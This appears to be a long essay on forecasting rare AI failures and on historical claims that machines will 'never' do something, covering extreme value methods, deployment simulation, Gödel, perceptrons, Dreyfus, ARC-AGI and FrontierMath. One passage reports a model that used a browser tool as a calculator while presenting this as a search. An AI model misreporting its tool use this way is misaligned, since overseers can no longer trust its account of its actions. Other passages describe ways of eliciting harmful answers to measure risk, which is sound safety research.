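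The method scores a prompt with probability *p* as −log(−log *p*). Jones and colleagues assumed that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the number of prompts they expected after release.

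They tried the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, which is useful, though the margin is wide. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

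Jones and colleagues assumed that users' prompts would be like the test prompts, only more numerous. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecasts can go badly wrong when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that users do send. Even when they drew both sets from the same collection of real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk of a reply that began with an offensive word, for all eleven models they tested. They point out that if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can use the common prompts to predict the rare behaviour. They propose training the model itself so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. This training cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret.

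OpenAI tries to make its tests resemble real use as closely as possible. Before releasing a new model, it takes recent conversations with an older one, removes the older model's last reply and has the new model write another. Across several releases, OpenAI compared its estimates for 20 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates it later observed. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were about ten times that. The method also revealed a new kind of misbehaviour, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. But in OpenAI's experiments, the method could not measure anything that happened less than once in 200,000 messages.

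*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on this method, separates two reasons why a test might miss a behaviour. The sample may be too small to contain it, or the auditors may fail to notice it. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 200,000 messages and OpenAI simulates 600,000. The sample will contain three cases on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. If auditors notice every case, finding nothing is about 20 times as likely for a model that never behaves this way as for one that does so at this rate. If they notice only half, the chance of finding nothing in the second model rises to 22% and the ratio drops to about 4.5.

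Researchers can also make rare answers more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth of an occurrence. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually have contained no harmful ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically check an unaltered model's half-finished answers and devote more computation to those that seem to be heading towards the rare failure.

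### When repeated failure is strong evidence

A failed test can still be evidence that an event is rare, and thousands of refusals are much stronger evidence than one. Angell and colleagues got no harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B to about 82% of the requests, even after 10,000 attempts at each. For each of those requests, the rule of three puts the chance of a harmful answer below about 3 in 10,000, at least for that wording and those settings.

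Suppose five teams try to get a model to do something, and each would have an even chance of succeeding if the model had the ability. If their chances are independent, all five would miss a real ability only 1 time in 32, so five failures favour "the model can't do it" by a factor of 32. But teams often share methods. If there is a 20% chance that all five are making the same mistake, such as using a faulty scoring program, that would hide the ability, the factor drops to about 4.4. Adding more teams that use the same methods could never raise it above 5, so a sixth team would do better to try a different one.

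Someone who thinks the model has the ability can always say that a better prompt would bring it out. Like "some day", this claim is testable only if its defenders say what kind of prompt, tool or budget would work and how likely it is to do so. The five teams' failures are evidence that next year's model will lack the ability only to the extent that it is like the one they tested.

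## What can justify "never": laws, proofs and their premises

An explanation of why no model could have an ability would apply to next year's model as well as the one the five teams tested. Laplace also trusted an explanation over a count. He called the sunrise far more certain than his formula implied, because someone who knows what regulates the days sees that "nothing at the present moment can arrest" it.

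The knowledge Laplace described applies "at the present moment", so it supports only a prediction about the near future. To justify "never", an explanation has to cover every future case. If it does, it gives people a reason to start with a high prior probability that the event is impossible, which 70 failures cannot do.

### Two claims that hold

For centuries inventors designed wheels that were supposed to turn forever while driving a mill. None worked, and in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would examine no more of them. Each failure showed only that one design did not work, but the law of conservation of energy, which physicists worked out in the 1840s, applies to every design. A machine that has returned to its starting position holds the same energy as before, so over a full turn it cannot have given out more than it took in.

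A subtler kind of machine would draw heat from the sea and turn all of it into work. This would conserve energy, but it would break the second law of thermodynamics, by which no engine running in a cycle can turn heat from a source at a single temperature entirely into work with no other effect. (The second law is statistical. A handful of molecules can briefly break it, but nobody could run a mill on them.)

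These laws rule out less than people often think. They allow things to move for an extremely long time, as planets do, as long as nobody tries to extract endless work from them. They also allow machines that run without fuel. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock wound by changes in air pressure rather than by hand.

The inventors' failures contributed to the case for conservation of energy. Hermann von Helmholtz's 1847 paper on the law started from the premise that perpetual motion is impossible. But there was also evidence that didn't depend on the inventors' wheels. James Joule had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, and the law has since held in chemistry, electricity and nuclear physics. Physicists learned the law by induction, so Hume's doubt applies to it too. It is still far better supported than a rule based only on the fact that every wheel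 so far has stopped, because if the law were false, many other experiments should have come out differently.

The other claim needs no experiments. A program halts if it eventually finishes. A general program that could decide whether any given program halts on a given input would be very useful. For example, someone could write a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. The general program would then settle Goldbach's conjecture without checking any numbers.

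Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this kind of general decision procedure is impossible. In its modern form, the proof supposes that someone has written the general program, called H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D reads the text of some program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it were given its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is "it halts", D runs forever.
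3. If H's answer is "it runs forever", D halts.

D is then given its own text as input. If H answers that D halts, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D halts, so H is wrong either way. Because the same construction works against any H that anyone could write, a longer record of failed attempts would add nothing to the proof.

Turing's proof rules out a program that can always correctly answer whether any given program will halt, but it allows one that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write and answers "don't know" about the rest. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A program on a computer with finite memory must either halt or return to an earlier state, so a larger computer could in principle determine which by tracking its states, though this could take far longer than the age of the universe.

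Extending the result from programs to every step-by-step method requires a further premise, the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a program can carry out any such method. Mathematicians can't prove the thesis, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea. They accept it partly because all the precise definitions they have tried have turned out to be equivalent to one another, so the case for this premise, too, rests partly on a record of past results.

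### Two reasoned claims that failed

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835) that people could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but "could never by any means study their chemical composition". He reasoned that astronomers can only look at stars, because nobody can touch one or bring back a sample.

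This was true, but Comte also needed the premise that looking cannot reveal what something is made of. By 1815 the German optician Joseph Fraunhofer had already mapped more than 500 dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element has its own set of lines, and used them to identify elements in the sun. In 1868 astronomers found a line in the solar spectrum that matched no known element. It came from helium, which chemists did not isolate on Earth until 1895.

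Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, asked in *The Outlook for the Flying-Machine*, an essay of October 1903 that he reprinted in 1906, whether flight might be among the "problems with which man can never cope". He thought it as good as demonstrated that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would make a practical machine for flying long distances.

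Newcomb's main argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. The arithmetic is right, but the lift from each square foot grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can make up the difference by flying about 41% faster. His conclusion depended on the premise that designers would enlarge one design and fly it at the same speed.

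The Wright brothers flew for 59 seconds that December and for 24 miles in October 1905, a fair distance even by Newcomb's standard. The spruce, muslin, propellers and petrol engine they used were all known, so Newcomb was wrong even about known materials. To justify "no combination", he needed to rule out the combinations nobody had tried, and he had no method for doing that. He argued from past failures instead, writing that ingenious contrivances would be "as vain in the future as they have been in the past".

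Turing's proof applies to any program someone proposes, and conservation of energy applies to a perpetual motion wheel of any design. Comte and Newcomb, by contrast, each assumed that the methods they could think of were the only ones.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in his conversational test, not whether the computers then available would. He also pointed out that one digital computer, with enough memory and speed and the right program, can mimic any other. An argument that AI will never do something therefore has to show, at least for digital computers, that no program could do it.

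*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptics' attempts at this kind of argument by whether they appeal to what no program can compute, what would take too long to compute, what a system cannot learn, what it lacks the capacity to represent, or a category error.

The best-known argument of the first kind starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this statement". If the axioms never lead to a contradiction, they don't prove the statement, so it is true.

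The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989, 1994) argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, whichever machine produces the proofs, and that the mind can therefore do something no machine can. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) repeats this argument as part of a case against AGI.

Gödel showed that every consistent machine of this type fails to prove some truths. Lucas and Penrose conclude that people are different, which requires the further premise that no similar limit applies to people. Turing had already objected in 1950 that this premise "has only been stated, without any sort of proof". He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since another might answer it correctly.

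The mathematician can know that Gödel's statement is true only if she knows that the axioms are consistent. She may be confident of this for simple axioms, but she would have no way to check it for axioms as complicated as a program that matched her own mind. She could still prove that if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true, but the machine can prove that too.

To defend their premise, Lucas argued that people reject contradictions when they find them, and Penrose argued that mathematicians can correct their errors. Neither argument seems enough, because someone who corrects the contradictions she notices may still hold others. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about numbers that it can never solve.

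Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would follow only that no machine can match an ideal mathematician on every statement of arithmetic. To conclude that no machine will ever diagnose patients, someone would also have to show that diagnosis depends on that ability, and neither of them tried to show this.

### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) contains theorems about the perceptron, a machine that could learn to classify pictures. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced it in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights.

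A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose its weights are *a* and *b* and its threshold is *t*. It must answer "no" when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must answer "yes" when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1, whatever values training gives the weights and threshold.

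Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, for perceptrons whose inputs are small detectors that take input from parts of a picture. To tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, at least one detector has to take input from every dot. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, some detector has to take input from a number of dots that grows without limit as the picture grows. The theorems are correct, so nobody will ever find an exception to them.

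Many readers took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. That conclusion depends on the premise that adding layers would not help, but it does help with the two-input problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a third can output "yes" when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers lacked a good way to train such networks.

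Minsky and Papert did not claim to have proved the premise. They called it "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way of training networks with several layers, and today's language models have many. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the lack of interest in neural networks in the 1970s. Anyone who abandoned them because of the theorems was also relying on Minsky and Papert's intuition.

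### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* has "never" in its title and defends it as a matter of mathematics. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps. The main ones are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
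3. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in this way.
4. AGI, meaning a machine with intelligence at least equal to a human's, is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith support step 3 by arguing that complex systems defeat the usual statistical methods, because what happens next depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information. This may well be true of brains and conversations. But Rapaport points out that they write that such systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To get from there to "impossible", they need the premise that there are no other types, and he finds that they do not defend it.

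Newcomb's argument had the same gap and also used the word "known". Rapaport also finds omissions in a much shorter list by Landgrebe and Smith. They count three types of mathematical logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more. Landgrebe and Smith also cite experts on complex systems who are more optimistic than they are and write that "complex systems are algorithmic".

Step 2 is at least as doubtful. People can't predict what a friend will say next, but they can hold a conversation with her. A machine would also need to say something sensible, which is different from predicting what a particular person would have said. Rapaport argues that most AI researchers aren't after perfect emulation, and that a machine only has to come within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have a reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, but human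 drivers have never been that reliable.

A more careful version of the argument appears in a comment on a forum post, *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*. The post objects that people built the internet and the global economy without being able to model them accurately. The commenter answers that this misses the point, because machines learn from samples and there is no representative sample of everything people might do, however well anyone understands the brain.

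This is a real difficulty for machine learning, but it does not settle how good a machine could become with an unrepresentative sample. The commenter was also unsure how closely a machine would need to match human intelligence. The difficulty applies only to machines that learn statistically from data, which is one of several ways to build a model.

### Learning that would take too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise of these arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program could in principle do it. But they claim that nobody could find that program by learning from data, because the search would take too long.

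Some searches grow this way. Suppose the time a search takes doubles with every extra binary digit in the problem. A computer that does a billion billion steps a second could finish a 60-digit problem in about a second, but a 100-digit problem would take about 40,000 years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, such as the square or cube, and intractable if no method can.

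Van Rooij and colleagues make the claim exact by imagining an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, whose behaviour is humanlike slightly more often than chance, and she needs only a non-negligible probability of succeeding.

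The proof connects her task to another problem, in which someone can draw examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. They know that either a short, efficient program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which is the case is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true. Since no fast method can tell the two cases apart, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

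Results like Hirahara's rest on an assumption related to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes P ≠ NP as still a conjecture. Most computer scientists believe it, so the lack of a proof is not a serious weakness.

The proof also covers every possible learning method, unlike the arguments of Newcomb and of Landgrebe and Smith. Its weakness is its description of what Dr Ingenia has to learn. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the examples are supposed to be of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on any examples that a program could efficiently generate. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow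 the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large public collection. Every step still works, and the conclusion becomes that no program can learn to label the photographs. Programs have done this since 2012. The proof would work just as well for the trivial task of deciding whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey.

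The proof therefore shows that no method can quickly learn everything a fast program could do. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. To reach their conclusion about AGI, van Rooij and colleagues also need the premise that human behaviour is among the things hard to learn. Guerzhoy says they suggest that limiting the proof to examples a program could efficiently generate is significant, but that this limit excludes too little. It allows, for example, behaviour generated by a cryptographic code designed to be unpredictable.

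Predicting the shape of an arbitrary protein is intractable, at least in the standard mathematical versions of the problem. But *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that living things use only a small, very regular subset of possible proteins, and that the AI system AlphaFold succeeded by learning that subset from known structures. *Computational Complexity* similarly suggests that AI and other advances have already brought most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equaled NP, without breaking codes.

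Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Encrypting messages with a secret key would not be a suitable example, because neither machines nor other people could learn to predict the results without the key, so a machine could match human ability without predicting them. Guerzhoy thinks a repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, the preferences a learning method starts with. The right bias can make it easy to solve a problem that would be hopeless for a blind search.

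van Rooij and colleagues do have an answer for people who are impressed by current systems. They allow that learning may work for "trivially simple situations", and they cite studies in which systems that had seemed humanlike did badly under stricter testing. They also argue that nobody could build a mind one ability at a time, because putting the parts together would amount to a fast method for the whole. That last argument inherits the gap in the proof. The studies are evidence about the systems that researchers tested, most of them several years old by now, and they have the ordinary limits of any record of failures. A theorem about how the difficulty grows also doesn't settle at what size a problem becomes unaffordable.

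Guerzhoy says that he hasn't proved the opposite. He accepts that human behaviour may be too hard to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Their conclusion is weaker than "never", because they apply it to systems that engineers might build "within the next few decades or so".

### The human brain as an existence proof

Enthusiasts often reply to all such arguments that human brains already do these things. Brains are physical objects, so no law of nature forbids a physical object from holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Because a single example refutes a claim of impossibility, this is a strong reply to anyone who compares AGI to perpetual motion, which has no example in nature.

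The existence of brains doesn't settle the matter by itself, however. Penrose agrees that the brain is physical but thinks it relies on physical processes that no computer can imitate. If he were right, the brain would show that some artificial object could think, but not that a digital computer could. He has not persuaded many physicists or neuroscientists.

It also doesn't answer van Rooij and colleagues, who grant that the program exists but deny that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Evolution produced the human brain, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. A child learns to behave like other people within a few years from a limited number of examples, which shows that human behaviour is learnable for something that starts with a human brain. It doesn't show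 whether engineers can give a machine an equally good start, which is again the question about inductive bias.

The brain argument also covers only abilities that people have, so it does not support claims about machines far more intelligent than any human. Nor does it show when machines will match human abilities. The sun is proof that nuclear fusion is possible, and physicists have understood roughly how it works since the 1930s, but no power station runs on fusion yet.

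Newcomb faced a version of this argument, because birds are heavier than air and still fly. He replied that the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly. He was right, because a person weighs far more than any flying bird, and knowing that birds fly does not show anyone how to build a flying machine. But birds did show that no law of nature keeps everything heavier than air on the ground, so Newcomb needed another reason to expect failure. The reasons he found applied only to machines like the ones he had imagined.

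## Claims that machines will never perform a given task

Newcomb judged all flying machines by the ones he could imagine, and Alan Turing thought people judged computers in much the same way. In the section "Arguments from Various Disabilities" of his 1950 paper, Turing described critics who grant that machines can do everything he has mentioned but insist that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Their examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

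### Turing's diagnosis

Turing wrote that critics usually offered no support for these claims. He believed most of them rested on "scientific induction", by which he meant generalising from the machines people had seen. An adult in 1950 had seen thousands of machines. They were ugly, and each had one narrow purpose and was useless for even a slightly different one. People naturally concluded that all machines had to be like this.

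Turing thought many of the limits people saw in machines arose because most machines could store very little. He wrote that complaining about machines' lack of varied behaviour was just another way of saying that they had little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare, but the computer he used in Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits. Engineers were already increasing storage, so the limits of earlier machines were poor evidence of what later ones could do.

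He also warned that "the works and customs of mankind" are not very suitable material for induction, because reliable results require examining a very large part of space and time. He pointed out that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Machines are also works of mankind, and people can choose to build them differently.

The diagnosis seems fair to critics who gave no reasons, but some did, and Turing answered them separately. Besides the argument from Gödel's theorem, he discussed Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her reason for doubt came from how the Engine works, and she was not making a claim about all machines. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree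 that her remark left open whether someone could build a machine that thinks for itself. Her evidence gave her no reason to believe that the Engine could think for itself.

Even if Turing was right about how people came to believe that machines would never do something, that doesn't make the belief false. Someone may begin to doubt machines because they know only crude ones, and later find a good argument for that doubt. Answering the argument requires finding a false premise or a bad step in it.

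Other critics argued that people cannot be machines, because no complete set of rules describes what a person will do. Turing replied that no one can ever justifiably say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict a new one. The program followed exact rules, but someone who saw only its answers could search for years without finding them.

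### What the sceptic predicted

People often simplify a sceptic's claim when they repeat it, so its original wording matters. Any machine that plays good chess refutes "no machine will ever play good chess", but if the claim was "no program that follows hand-written rules will play good chess", only a program that follows such rules can refute it. A sceptic may also add a deadline, such as "not before 1970". "No machine plays good chess" is a statement about the present, though people often remember it as a prediction.

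### Dreyfus on chess

In 1957 the AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1964 the RAND Corporation hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI research that Simon and Allen Newell were leading there. As Brey (2001) recounts, Dreyfus concluded that the research had shown computers could solve certain types of problems, but had given no insight into intelligence itself and was taking completely the wrong approach.

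Chess was one of Hubert Dreyfus's examples. A ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program in 1960, and in 1965 no program could yet beat an amateur. In 1967 Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) goes through the moves. Seymour Papert's reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess", with a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus".

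Dreyfus objected to the common version of this story, in which a philosopher says that computers will never play chess and then loses to one. He maintained that he had only been reporting the state of the art in 1965, when no program could play even amateur chess and Simon's deadline was two years away. On that reading, Greenblatt's program made his report out of date but did not refute it. Simon's prediction did fail, because no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

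But Dreyfus had also made the larger claim that some kinds of thinking could not be programmed into a digital computer. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas, with chess in the third, and held that programs could fully handle only the two simplest. A chess player has far too many possible continuations to examine them all, and Dreyfus thought that good players first "zero in" on the promising part of the board. He expected programs to run into difficulties sooner or later because they could not do this.

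IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. It refuted the idea that a program needs human insight to play championship chess, but not the idea that such programs lack that insight, because it played largely without it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, was stronger than Deep Blue and examined only tens of thousands of positions a second. That looks more like zeroing in on good moves, but AlphaZero's neural network had learned to do this from millions of games, not from rules written by its designers.

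Dreyfus's case was strongest against AI that relied on explicit rules and symbols. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, describes two opposed visions of what computers could be, and AlphaZero is much closer to the second, modeling the brain. In 2007 Dreyfus said he figured he had won, since AI researchers had given up. He had a good claim to have won on method, but the researchers had not given up on the goal, and his success against one method was little evidence of how well the next would do.

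### What language models could not learn from text

From about 2020, sceptics made similar claims about language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Some argued that text does not contain certain knowledge, so a model could not learn it from any amount of text.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a careful version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on the words cannot learn it. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two people stranded on different islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. But when the other faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words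 with bears or sticks.

In an appendix to their paper, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone. The claim was only about models trained this way, and it soon proved false. In May 2020, before Bender and Koller had presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text. After seeing a few examples, its largest version got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

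Correct sums don't refute Bender and Koller's general argument, because they don't show that a model has connected words with a speaker's intentions. But then sceptics can't use the argument alone to predict what a model will fail to answer. To claim that language models will never perform a given task, they have to add a prediction that a test could refute, as Bender and Koller did with arithmetic.

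Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a podcast interview in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text in the world explains this. By early 2023, OpenAI's chat models could correctly say what happens to the object. They may have learned LeCun's own example, since the interview was online by then, but anyone can check this by asking about a different object on a different surface. It is more likely that his premise was wrong. Few people write down that objects move with tables, but they write a great deal about trays, carts and ships, from which a model can work it out.

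LeCun could still be right that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. A model that can predict what will happen to a cup on a moving table may be unable to guide a robot carrying a cup.

In a passage reproduced on *Terence Tao*, a wiki page about the mathematician, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that every time people have said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI has done it with better pattern-matching. One of his examples is the psychologist Gary Marcus, who, he says, declared in 2020 that scaling had failed, at a time when GPT-2 could not add 2 and 1. But the words he quotes from Marcus are advice to "consider investing in different approaches", not a prediction that scaling will never work. Alexander's "every time" may also partly reflect a selection effect, because people are more likely to remember a claim that a machine has dramatically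 refuted than one that no machine has yet tested.

### ARC-AGI, a test designed to be hard for AI

A benchmark, a fixed set of problems with agreed scoring, makes it much easier to say exactly what machines cannot do. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches did poorly on the benchmark for five years.

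For years, language models grew enormously without solving the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) attributes the eventual breakthrough to models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. Language models without this extra step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The claim that AI would never solve these puzzles was therefore wrong, but the narrower claim that larger models alone would not solve them was still correct seven years later.

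The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 that March. It consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People have solved all the games. The best AI score at launch was 0.37% according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and about 0.5% according to the foundation's revised paper.

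The scoring penalises wasted moves, so these figures are not shares of games solved. For each level, it divides the human action count by the AI's and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human benchmark scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can remember between requests and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives a score of 99.9% with a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the standard harness.

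The foundation had not said that AI would never do well on the games. Its paper describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". But its staff had guessed that AI would keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. That guess proved wrong within six months, as ARC Prize itself reported. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

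A low score on a new benchmark of this kind is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because the designers choose tasks partly for being hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Suppose there are 100 kinds of puzzle that people find easy, and AI can do 60 of them. Designers can build a test from the other 40, and AI will score close to zero. If AI then learns 39 of those, designers can build another test from the last one, and AI will again score close to zero, even though it can now do 99 of the 100.

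### FrontierMath

FrontierMath contains original problems by professional mathematicians, and those in its hardest part, Tier 4, can take experts weeks. Research in Poland (2025) reports that, according to people who worked on it, no mathematician could solve all 50 Tier 4 problems. At the launch in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for that month and says most leading models scored zero. The record rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and to 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test.

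Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, had published a claim about the easier tiers that was limited to existing models. The best score on those tiers in October 2025 was 29%, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examined how much a model's score would rise with more attempts. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. All the models together had solved 57%, and Epoch AI estimated that they would stay below 70% even with unlimited attempts.

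Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, without success. It acknowledged that this couldn't distinguish "impossible" from "unlikely". If a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts and has an 88% chance of failing 132 times in a row.

The estimate applied only to the models of October 2025, so a later model's success could not refute it. At the time, Epoch AI was forecasting that some model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. A reader who saw only the headline might easily have remembered the estimate as a limit on AI.

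### Flawed tests, leaks and harnesses

When a machine passes a test, one reply from sceptics is that the test was faulty. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, changed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7.

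The early scores are therefore not directly comparable with Astra's, but the errors can explain only a small part of the rise. The best model of July 2025 scored 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. At least 29 of those 48 needed no correction, so the model solved at most about 10% of the problems that were correct from the start. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set, or 97.6%.

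Another reply is that the answers leaked into training. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. If GPT-5.4 Pro had benefited from this, it should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. With so few problems, the difference may be chance, but it does not support the suspicion of a leak. It is also not direct evidence about Astra, a later model.

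The suspicion is better founded for the older ARC puzzles. The files represent each colour by a number, and the foundation did not say in its prompt which number meant which colour. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours anyway. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, and suspects that companies may have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

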